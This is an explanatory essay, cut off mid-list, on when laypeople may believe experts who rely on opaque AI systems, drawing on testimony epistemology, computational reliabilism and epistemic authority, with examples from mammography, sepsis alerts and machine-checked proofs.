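# Trusting experts who rely on AI they cannot fully check

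## How laypeople learn from experts, and where AI enters

People learn most of what they know about their own health, legal position or savings from experts. The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that studies this kind of learning. "Testimony" here means any statement that someone offers as true and from which a hearer can learn, including a doctor's letter, a lawyer's advice or a stranger's directions. A layperson is someone who lacks the training to judge a claim and depends on an expert for it. Patients, clients, jurors and investors are laypeople in this sense, and so are experts outside their own field, such as a surgeon with a tax problem.

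Experts have always taken much of what they say from other people. They now take some of it from AI systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow and whose output the expert often does not verify. This creates a testimonial chain, in which each source passes on what it took from the one before. Here the chain runs from the AI system to the expert to the layperson. Philosophers ask what the layperson is entitled to believe. A person is entitled to a belief if they are within their rights, as someone trying to get at the truth, to hold it, whether or not they can state the reasons.

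### When a hearer may believe a speaker

Hardly anyone in the field doubts that testimony can give knowledge. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers disagree about the conditions under which testimony gives knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sorts their answers into two main camps.

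Reductionists, whose view goes back to Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens one's entitlement to a belief, such as news that the laboratory mixed up its samples. The name "reductionist" comes from the claim that learning from others reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, I hear someone say something, remember that she has usually been right, and infer that it is probably true. The view appeals mainly because it rules out gullibility. Without a requirement like this, a reader would be entitled to believe any anonymous blogger they knew nothing against.

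The demand is hard to meet. If the reasons must show that people in general tell the truth, a hearer would have to confirm a great deal of history, medicine and biology in person, and nobody has the time. If they need only show that this speaker is reliable on this occasion, the demand is easier to meet, but three-year-olds still fail to meet it, and they surely learn things from their parents. A traveller who asks a stranger in an unfamiliar country the way to the hotel also fails to meet it.

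Anti-reductionists, following Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer needs no positive reasons to believe what people say. The hearer may believe it unless a defeater turns up, much as people may trust their eyes without first proving that they work. Some add that the hearer must stay alert for defeaters. Critics answer with cases such as a notebook dropped by aliens, written in what looks like English, saying that tigers have eaten the aliens' friends. The person who finds it has no defeater, but also no reason to believe it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position. She argues that the hearer needs only enough reason to make believing not irrational, but that the speaker must in fact be reliable.

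For most visits to the doctor, reductionists and anti-reductionists agree that the patient is justified in trusting what she is told, because she has some positive reasons (a licence on the wall, earlier advice that worked) and no defeater. They diverge again when doctors use AI. A reductionist will ask whether the patient's good experience of doctors, much of it from before they used AI, still supports what they tell her now. An anti-reductionist will ask whether learning that AI contributed to the advice is itself a defeater.

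Philosophers also dispute whether speakers can pass on knowledge they lack. The traditional view is that they cannot, just as people cannot remember what they never knew. Lackey's counterexample is a creationist teacher who does not believe in evolution but teaches it faithfully from sound textbooks. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge that she lacks. If Lackey is right, a doctor who merely relays a reliable source could give a patient knowledge, even if the doctor has no settled belief on the matter.

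### Why a layperson can rarely check an expert

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is usually bad advice to tell a careful layperson to look into a matter for herself. She has not done the inquiry that would support the expert's claim, is not competent to do it, and perhaps could never become so. She cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. But she can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reason to believe the claim, and Hardwig thinks this is enough to make her own belief in it rational. Otherwise, he points out, people would become less rational the more their culture knew, since each of them would hold a larger share of beliefs on someone else's word.

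Hardwig's examples are medical. A patient may suspect that her doctor is incompetent, but to confirm it she would generally have to know what doctors know. She can sensibly ask several physicians about the local cardiologists, but then she is relying on more experts. She may raise a good objection, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether it is good. Hardwig lets her refuse to defer only if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, later gave a more hopeful account of the signs a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree.

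Not everyone accepts Hardwig's further claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p at all. He foresaw this objection and replied that it matters little as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

Two of Hardwig's other points matter more once experts use AI. He argues that experts are themselves laypeople much of the time, even within their own fields. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was produced. Experts therefore relied on things they could not check before AI. But Hardwig also held that a sound chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". The evidence for the physics paper was spread among dozens of people, but someone held each piece. When a link in the chain is an AI system, it is less clear that anyone holds the evidence for that link.

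### A patient, a radiologist and a system that reads mammograms

Suppose a woman of 55 goes for a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that doctors use to look for cancer before there are symptoms. An AI system trained on many past mammograms examines the images first, scores how likely cancer is, and marks any area that looks suspicious. A radiologist, the doctor who interprets these images, then reads them with the score and marks on the screen and decides whether to call her back. A few days later she gets a letter. Her mammogram shows no sign of cancer, and her next one is due in two years.

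She hears a plain statement from a doctor. She does not learn that a system read the images, what score it gave, or whether the radiologist had formed a view before seeing the score. He may have paused over a faint shadow, noticed that the score was low and moved on, or he may have seen nothing to pause over. The letter would be the same either way. She also does not learn how often the system misses cancers in women like her, which the radiologist may not know either. Many patients would want to know at least that AI was involved. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults call it extremely or very important that a provider tells them.

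In Hardwig's terms, the patient has good reason to believe that the radiologist has good reason to believe that she is clear. The radiologist's reasons are partly what he saw on the scan and partly a number from the AI.

### Opacity, and three ways of being unable to check

That number is hard to question because the system produces it by passing the brightness of each point in the image through millions of numerical settings acquired in training, with no line of argument for a person to read. This is usually called opacity, and the standard definition comes from Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether to accept the result. This is a weak condition. A blood test is opaque in this sense to most of the people who order one, but they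 could learn how it works with some study. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if, given the person's nature, knowing all those elements is impossible. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations whose steps are so fast and complex that no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce them. Koskinen (2023), *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, applies essential opacity to AI, including image classifiers. From here on, "opacity" will mean this stronger condition: people cannot follow the steps from input to output, even with training.

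Humphreys attributes opacity to the limits of the people who face it, but Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from those limits. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, treats opacity as a matter of degree. That seems right for mammograms, where a system that marks the suspicious area is easier to deal with than one that gives only a score.

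Opacity is also older than computers. According to a 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber, people have no access to many of their own brain processes, though they can track the inputs and outputs. An experienced radiologist often cannot say exactly how he spotted a tumour at a glance, but he can point to the edge that bothered him, and a colleague with the same training can look at it and disagree. So if something about AI is troubling, it cannot be opacity alone, and much depends on what else people can check.

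People who say that an expert "cannot fully check" an AI system may mean any of three things.

They may mean that nobody could follow the reasoning. Suppose the system gives a high score to a breast in which the radiologist sees nothing wrong, and marks no particular spot. He cannot retrace the system's steps, and he has no feature to inspect. Until a further test or time settles the matter, he can judge the score only by how well the system did on past cases.

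Or they may mean that the expert could check but lacks the time. For example, a system condenses four hundred pages of hospital notes into one page, and the doctor has fifteen minutes before the patient comes in. She could understand all of the notes, but she can't read them in that time. More staff or a longer appointment would solve this problem, but not the problem of opacity.

Sometimes an expert can verify an AI system's answer but not how the system reached it. For example, the system might mark a cluster of tiny white specks that a radiologist had missed. Once he looks, he sees them too and knows what they can indicate, and a tissue sample can settle whether they do. Since he can check the finding, it hardly matters how the system picked out the specks.

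The difference matters to the patient. When the radiologist has verified the answer, the chain ends with a person who has the evidence, as Hardwig said it should. When he lacked the time, the chain could have ended that way but did not, and the patient has no way to tell. When nobody could follow the reasoning and nothing else bears on the answer, the chain ends with only a track record. A single system can put the same radiologist in all of these positions in one morning. A mark on the image gives him something to verify, but a low score, the kind of result reported in the example letter, gives him nothing in particular to look at. He can check it only by reading the whole mammogram again as if the system were not there.

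### How common such chains are

Experts who use AI are now common, at least in medicine. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, said in a press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which gives the full results, shows that the 81% includes 9% who are unsure which AI tools their practice offers, while the 38% counts only users. Counting only those who use at least one AI tool, the share rose from 38% to 72%, still close to double in three years. The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February 2026 and relied on their own reports of their AI use.

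Most of this use is unlike the mammogram case. The most common use is summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes are next (30%), followed by billing codes, charts and visit notes (28%) and summaries of patients' charts (28%). Only 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis. So the typical doctor in the survey has a summary or draft that she could check against the original if she had the time, rather than a score that nobody could explain.

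Some of these uses go beyond paperwork, since a summary of research can decide a treatment. Anupam Jena of Harvard and colleagues studied how about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions, between January 2024 and June 2026. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Many of the questions were outside the asker's own specialty. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post on the study, puts the share between 35% and 88%, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine highest. On such questions, clinicians can judge an answer better than their patients can, but they are partly laypeople themselves.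 The study covers what clinicians asked, not whether the answers were right. AI use is spreading among doctors. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports a November survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily.

### Four views of the expert's reliance

Whether this should trouble the patient depends on how one understands the radiologist's reliance on the system. On one view, a well-tested AI system is an instrument like any other, and the patient may believe a radiologist who uses it just as she may believe one who uses an X-ray machine. On a second view, a system that judges better than the radiologist is an authority, and he should defer to it much as the patient defers to him. A third view draws on the argument, discussed by Koskinen, that science needs accountable agents.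 On this view, someone must be able to answer for the claim, and no AI system can. On the last view, experts should be able to explain what they assert, so a radiologist who has only a score should not tell the patient flatly that she is clear.

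## The view that a well-tested AI is an instrument like any other

When a family doctor tells a patient that his potassium is normal, she is usually passing on a number from a laboratory machine. She may not know how the machine measures potassium. The patient still learns that his potassium is normal, because the laboratory calibrates the machine and regularly tests it on samples of known concentration. People who see a well-tested AI as an instrument like any other think an expert may rely on an opaque system if it is reliable and there is good evidence that it is. They think her report to a layperson is then worth as much as one based on a laboratory test.

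On this view, the radiologist in the mammogram example needs to know whether anyone has checked how often low scores have been wrong in women like his patient, and what they found. He does not need to know how the system arrived at her score.

### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of the view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek worked out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018). It adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not have to know how the process works, so people who know nothing about retinas are justified in believing what they see. Durán and Formanek hold that, in the same way, someone who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity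 in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the definition to any computational process, including AI. Under this definition, a person is justified in accepting an output for a given task if and only if the process is reliable for that task. For example, a system that reliably finds tumours may not reliably predict how fast they will grow.

A good record is evidence of reliability but is not the same thing. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one with a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time. A system without that propensity might still have done well so far by luck, or because the early cases were easy.

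In its standard form, Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone has reason to think it is. That would not help a hospital choose between two opaque systems, so Durán and Formanek also require anyone who claims that the process is reliable to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of methods ends. A person who only believes an output need not justify the process behind it.

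They name four sources of evidence. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply them to medicine, and imagine an AI system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. For such a system, the evidence might look like this:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares the system's answers with known solutions, to see whether it computes what its designers meant it to compute. Validation compares its answers with the world, for example with the doses that worked for earlier patients.
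- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. If they all recommend about the same dose, the result is less likely to be an accident of one design.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Methods that have worked elsewhere count in a system's favour. Durán's example of a failure is Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
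- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgment of the people who build, supervise and use the system.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence of reliability on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger evidence, because these rest on mathematics, but they offer no way to measure how much stronger. Durán and Jongsma give expert knowledge more weight, since medicine depends on it heavily. They also count transparency as an indicator of reliability, because a partial view of how a system works can strengthen the case for its reliability without settling it.

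Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify trusting an AI system. He discusses one that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a system separates two groups, was 0.954, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In Durán's view, this score does not justify believing that any given person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in criminology connects it to the curve of a person's mouth. He therefore asks for evidence of technical performance, and also for evidence that a system fits established science and that other researchers have tested and debated it.

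This is sensible, but it makes the view more demanding than it first appears. If a reliable system only had to be usually right, a face classifier that stayed accurate on new photographs would qualify. The best defence of Durán's extra requirement is that a system with no scientific basis probably would not stay accurate. Someone then has to understand the subject well enough to judge whether the system has such a basis, even if nobody can follow the computation.

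Durán and Jongsma also separate believing an output from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of serious infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once as a precaution, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both may be justified in believing the system, but its reliability does not determine which course they should take.

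### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that opaque AI should be treated in the same way. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) points out that knowledge of drugs often consists of an association between taking the drug and getting better, with little theory behind it and no clear mechanism. The same is true of most AI systems that learn from data. Researchers manage the risk of drugs through randomized trials, in which they assign patients by chance to the drug or a comparison treatment and see who does better. On this view, if a trial is enough to justify prescribing lithium, it should also be enough to justify using an AI system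 that reads scans.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View and accepts it for some decisions, but thinks it falls short when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In a case he takes from other philosophers, an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can list the side effects but cannot tell her why the system ranks this above the alternatives. A defender might answer that doctors often cannot explain why one drug works better than another either. But doctors can learn from a drug trial how many patients did better on each treatment, and a bare ranking does not include that information. So some of what Holm's patient lacks is a comparison of results, which good testing could supply.

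A more serious difficulty is that AI systems can go wrong in ways that a trial will miss. Ratti and Zuchowski describe systems that learn shortcuts, relying on a nonmedical feature of the images that happened to accompany the disease in the training data. People usually notice only when the system starts to misclassify images without that feature. The world can also change. A system that learned to recognize COVID-19 from the symptoms of the first wave could get worse as the virus mutated, and its users might not anticipate this if they did not know which symptoms it relied on.

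Drug trials do not always predict how well a drug will work in practice, because bacteria become resistant and trial volunteers are often healthier than other patients. But the molecule in the pharmacy is the one that was tested, while a developer can revise an AI system from one month to the next. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that the comparison gives a reason to research what the equivalent of drug testing would be for AI, but does not show that trials will work. Drug testing establishes whether a molecule works and also produces the information doctors need to use it, such as the dose and the kind of patient. The equivalent for AI would test the system together with its alert threshold, its patients and the staff who act on its alerts.

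### Whether the expert has to know

So far the expert has believed what she passed on, but Lackey's example of a creationist teacher suggests that she may not need to. The teacher rejects evolution, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her textbook lessons. Lackey concludes that what matters is whether a speaker's statements are reliable, not whether she believes them.

Suppose a radiologist privately distrusts the AI system, but his hospital has tested it thoroughly and requires him to report its findings. Lackey's reasoning implies that his patient can learn from him if the system is reliable and he reports its findings accurately. Whether he *ought* to assert something he knows only second-hand is a separate question, which Lackey addresses in another case, about a doctor.

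Some philosophers read the teacher case differently. They say the pupils get their knowledge from the biologists behind the textbooks, and the teacher only passes it on. On this reading, knowledge can pass through someone who lacks it, but it still starts with someone who has it. With an opaque AI system, there may be no such person. A defender of the instrument view can reply that people learn the temperature from thermometers, which know nothing. But this reply drops the teacher case and assumes that AI systems are like thermometers, which is what the view was supposed to establish.

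The classroom differs from the clinic in two other ways. First, thousands of teachers and reviewers read the same sentence in a textbook, so someone is likely to complain if it is wrong. An AI system's output about one patient is new, and perhaps only one doctor will ever read it, so nobody else has checked it even though other people have tested the system. This matters most for systems that compose text, where a single answer may contain dozens of separate claims. Second, a teacher repeats what she read more or less unchanged, while a doctor often has to translate the output into other words. For example, the system gives a score of 4 out of 100, and the doctor writes in a letter that there is no sign of cancer. Even if the score is perfectly reliable, that sentence is reliable only if someone has chosen the cut-off well.

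### Reliable where, and for whom

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket went out of control about 37 seconds after launch and destroyed itself. Part of its guidance software came unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked reliably. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside.

Durán, who uses this example elsewhere, accepts that algorithms may be only locally reliable. He thinks this explains what happened to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. (Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong, since treatment customs differ.)

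A better-measured case concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly if doctors do not treat it. Epic, a company whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, supplied them with a model that repeatedly scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis. According to the company, its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test in the journal *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were as follows:

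| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was right. Of all the patients, 6.6% had sepsis, compared with 5.4% of those without an alert, so the absence of an alert meant very little. A doctor who told a family not to worry because there was no alert would have had hardly any more reason to say so than without the system.

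How often an alert is right also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. Suppose the same model ran on a ward where one patient in five had sepsis, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as in Michigan. Of 1,000 patients, it would flag about 66 of the 200 with sepsis and 137 of the 800 without, so about one alert in three would be right. A doctor cannot tell from a single accuracy figure supplied by the developer which of these situations she is in.

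Epic objected that hospitals have to adjust the model before they use it. In 2022 it released a revised version with a different definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. The Michigan figures therefore don't measure how good today's systems are. But in both its objection and its new advice, Epic concedes that the model's reliability has to be established at each hospital.

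The case is awkward for computational reliabilism. Before 2021, a doctor could have read the company's figures and sensibly concluded that the model was reliable. Since it was not reliable in her hospital, the theory implies that she was not justified in believing its scores, though nothing available to her showed this. Her patients relied on her word, and whether they could learn anything from it depended on a local test that nobody had yet published.

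Even a local test doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Humphreys argued that one terrible mistake can stop people treating a system as reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) illustrates this with a face-recognition system that places suspects at crime scenes and, after an excellent record, identifies the wrong person. That may matter little if DNA evidence is also available, but a great deal if the match is most of the case. Durán traces such errors to a reliability indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and argues that people should suspend or revise their trust on those grounds. This seems right, but a missing indicator is easier to find after the mistake than before, and a juror hears only that the system is rarely wrong.

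### Whether the right to trust people extends to machines

Some philosophers have tried to justify reliance on computers without asking for this much evidence. They start from Tyler Burge's view that a person may accept what someone presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. This is a form of anti-reductionism about testimony, which goes back to Reid. Burge extended it to computer-assisted mathematical proofs, and others extended it to simulations. They argue that if people may believe their eyes and their colleagues without first checking either, scientists may believe their simulations.

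Symons and Alvarado's *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019) rejects the last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), their first argument concerns what Burge calls a transparent conveyor, a method that passes on a result without affecting the grounds for believing it. Burge thinks computer-assisted proofs meet this condition, because if the steps are purely mathematical, so are the reasons for believing the conclusion. But the builders of a simulation replace continuous equations with approximations, adjust parameters until the output looks right, and join components that nobody has combined before. Each of these steps can introduce errors that have nothing to do with the original theory, so each needs its own evidence.

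Their second argument is that a software team's competence and sound methods do not show that its product works. Similarly, people want to see that someone is good at sums before trusting them to do sums correctly, and the soundness of the rules of arithmetic is not enough.

Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, considers a layperson who hears that a hurricane is coming. She is entitled to believe the weather forecaster, even if she doesn't know that a computer model is involved. She is trusting him and the wider expert community to have checked their tools. The forecaster is not entitled to trust the model in the same way, because others rely on him and his colleagues to check it. If this is right, a patient's entitlement to believe her radiologist does not entitle the radiologist to believe the AI.

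Computational reliabilists can agree with nearly all of this. They ask for validation, robustness checks and a track record rather than trusting a computer by default, and this is the kind of evidence that Symons and Alvarado find missing. Alvarado agrees that simulations are instruments, and infers that they should be accepted only after years of sceptical testing, as Galileo's telescopes were. The encyclopedia questions whether the two positions are so far apart. Durán and Formanek rely on a chain of reliable methods with no stated end, which may not differ much from a chain of entitlements.

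Symons and his co-author Jack Horner raise a further objection, which applies even to systems with good test results. They argue that software errors do not follow the patterns that ordinary statistics assume, and that large programs have far too many possible paths for anyone to test them all. Good results on some inputs may therefore be weak evidence about others. A hospital using a medical classifier can partly answer this objection by taking a random sample of its own patients, comparing the system's answers with what turned out to be true, and estimating the error rate. This works however strange the software is inside, because the hospital is sampling patients rather than paths through the code. The estimate holds as long as the patients and the system stay much the same. It does not show how the system fails, though, which is where Alvarado thinks opacity does most harm.

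### Proofs that a small program can check

The instrument view is strongest in mathematics, where Burge's argument about computers began. AI systems can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A proof may run to many thousands of lines, and the system that wrote it may be completely opaque, but mathematicians don't need to trust that system or know its track record because Lean's kernel checks the proof. The kernel is a comparatively small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof if the AI has made a mistake. Mathematicians do need to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but if they have doubts, they can run the proof through a second, independently written checker.

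People still have to check carefully that the formal statement expresses what they meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that ignores these conventions can look like a famous conjecture but be much easier to prove. Its assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them. When Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, and any mathematician in the field can do it.

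A layperson who hears from a mathematician that a software-checked theorem is true has excellent reason to believe it, perhaps better than for most theorems that people have checked by eye. The written proof contains all the evidence, and anyone with the right software can check it again, even if nobody understands why the theorem is true.

Parts of medicine work a little like this. A program can compare a prescription with the patient's weight, the maximum dose and a list of known drug interactions, and the check works the same whether a doctor or an AI system wrote the prescription. A biopsy can settle whether a mark on a mammogram is cancer, though it is invasive and takes several days. But no comparable check exists for a low score, or for the summaries of research that are now the most common use of AI among US doctors. A program can confirm that a cited article exists, but not that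 the summary represents it fairly or that the article's findings apply to the patient.

In law, a program can look up whether a case is real and whether a quoted sentence appears in it. Whether the case supports the client's argument is a matter of interpretation, and two competent judges may disagree about it. In finance, software can confirm that accounts balance or recalculate the tax due on a set of figures, but it cannot confirm that a pension fund will do well, because the evidence does not exist yet. Even when a calculation is fully checkable, someone has to confirm that the software was given the right question. A tax program can show that the total follows from the entries on the form, but not that the client remembered to mention the flat she rents out.

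## The view that AI is an authority to which experts defer

A doctor who gets a potassium measurement from a laboratory machine still has to work out what is wrong with her patient. But a system that reads mammograms judges whether a scan shows cancer, which is the radiologist's own task, and it may be right more often than he is. People who see such a system as an authority think that the radiologist's relation to it is roughly like his patient's relation to him. The patient defers to the radiologist, meaning that she adopts his judgment because it is his, and this is reasonable even though she cannot follow his reasoning. On this view, whatever makes her deference reasonable can also show when the radiologist may defer to the system.

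### From experts to opaque AI

The fullest argument for comparing AI with experts is in Ross's *AI and the expert* (2022). Philosophers who ask how transparent AI should be usually compare it with ordinary people making ordinary decisions, who ought to be able to give reasons that make sense to most others. Ross prefers to compare it with specialists, who cannot give such reasons. A patient trusts her doctor without following his reasoning because medical schools, licensing boards and professional bodies vouch for doctors and can strike off bad ones. Ross concludes that people value transparency in AI mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, and that they may use an opaque system, even where mistakes do serious harm, if they can establish that it deserves trust in some other way.

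The argument does not license every opaque system. Ross turns Hardwig's reasons why a layperson cannot check an expert into conditions for using opaque AI where people could get hurt:

- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale at which the system will do it.
- No transparent model could do it in practice.
- Nobody can explain the system satisfactorily in the time that the task allows.

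Ross accepts that these conditions may exclude many systems already in use. Taken literally, they would probably exclude the one that reads mammograms, since radiologists already read millions a year. The same paper offers another guideline that is easier to apply, which is to consider whether a transparent process, human or machine, could do the task equally well, and whether the benefits of success outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task at all. A system that reliably found cancers that radiologists miss might pass this test.

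Laypeople also take comfort when many independently trained experts agree. Ross suggests that agreement among several opaque models, with different designs and different training data, could serve the same purpose, and that standards bodies could certify AI systems much as boards certify doctors. But medical institutions earned their reputation over a long time, and AI has had little time to do so. Ross tentatively proposes counting epochs (complete passes through a system's training data) instead of years. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an epoch trains a system without testing it, and a system can go through the same data a thousand times and learn the same misleading shortcut each time.

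Certifying an AI system would also differ from licensing a doctor. Examiners can ask a doctor why she ruled out a stroke and can judge her answer, even if her reasoning is opaque to her patients. If a system is opaque to everyone, examiners can look only at its results and at how its developers built and tested it, which is much the same evidence that computational reliabilists ask for. The comparison with experts adds an institution that collects this evidence and can withdraw its approval, so that a radiologist does not have to judge the tests himself.

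### Artificial epistemic authorities

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. A source is an authority for a person on a subject if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach her goals in that subject, such as having true beliefs, and if it can do so because it is in a much better position than she is. Authority in this sense is relative to the person, so the same system for spotting skin cancer could be an authority for a family doctor but not for a leading dermatologist.

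Many philosophers assume that an authority has beliefs and gives testimony, and that giving testimony requires an intention to communicate. Today's AI systems probably have neither beliefs nor intentions. Rico Hauswald, who introduced the idea of artificial epistemic authorities, changes the definition so that they can qualify. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reports that Hauswald starts from deference and finds that people already defer to things other than AI that lack beliefs or do not testify. If superior reliability is what matters, some AI systems can be authorities in the same sense as people. Lange agrees, and argues that any definition requiring beliefs must be wrong because it is so plausible that some AI systems already serve as authorities. An opponent could as easily keep the definition and conclude that people are wrong to think of AI systems as authorities.

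Bell doubts that changing definitions helps much with the practical questions. He would keep the old concepts and treat an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, as scientists do when they use one thing as a model for another. This requires asking which similarities the reasoning depends on and whether they hold. He reads Ross's argument as an example of this method. The method lets a radiologist decide whether to defer without first deciding whether software has beliefs.

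### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

If the system is an authority for the radiologist, he still has to decide what to do with his own view of the scan. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should pre-empt one's own reasons, which means replacing them rather than being weighed with them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces the idea to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Lange calls its application to AI "AI Preemptionism" and gives the main argument for it, which appeals to track records. If a source is right more often than I am, I do best by adopting its answers, because mixing in my own judgment will only make me less accurate.

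Suppose, using invented numbers, that the radiologist and the system each judge whether 100 women should come back for more tests. The system is right about 90 of them, he is right about 80, and they differ about 20. Because the question is yes-or-no, one of them must be right whenever they differ. The system is therefore right in 15 of those 20 cases and he is right in 5, which accounts for the gap of 10. If he follows the system in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, he gets about 85 right, compared with 90 if he always follows it and 80 if he always follows his own view. This compromise gives about five fewer correct answers than always deferring, though it sounds more responsible.

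Some philosophers apply this reasoning to experts in general. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* argues that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject, and that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking helps conspiracy theories spread. There is also some evidence that adding human judgment can do harm. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to them on complex medical reasoning tasks, though it adds that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

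The argument is weakest on the five cases that the radiologist got right and the system got wrong. If he could recognize them, he would get 95 right, more than either he or the system gets alone. Even if he recognized them imperfectly, he would do better than the system as long as he was right more often than not when he overrode it. The overall scores do not show whether he can do this.

The record itself may also be poor evidence. Most systems that read images use deep learning. Duede argues that neither the general success of this technique in science nor a particular model's results on new data is enough by itself to justify believing that the model is reliable. That seems too strong for a hospital that regularly tests the system on a random sample of its own patients, but it is a fair warning to a hospital that relies on results from elsewhere.

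Lange rejects pre-emption on other grounds, arguing that familiar objections to it become more serious when the authority is an AI system. An authority can overlook something that a less expert person knows. A radiologist impressed by a system's record may assume that its output already reflects his reasons, when the system had only the image. Human experts also hesitate and contradict themselves, which warns people that something is wrong, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs. (Some systems do have them, since a score near the middle of the scale suggests uncertainty, if the scores mean what they appear to mean.) Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasons for an unexplained verdict gets no new ones, so if another doctor later questions the diagnosis, she can say only that the system gave it.

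Lange therefore defends a "total evidence" view, on which the AI system's output counts heavily but joins the expert's other reasons. In practice, the expert defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference under any of four conditions:

- Domain mismatch. The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system. For example, the woman has breast implants, and the developers tested the system only on women without them.
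- Reliability undermining. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same error, such as missing cancers in dense breast tissue.
- Conflicting authority. Another person or system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- Novel evidence. The expert has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The woman may have mentioned a lump, for instance, when the system received only her scan.

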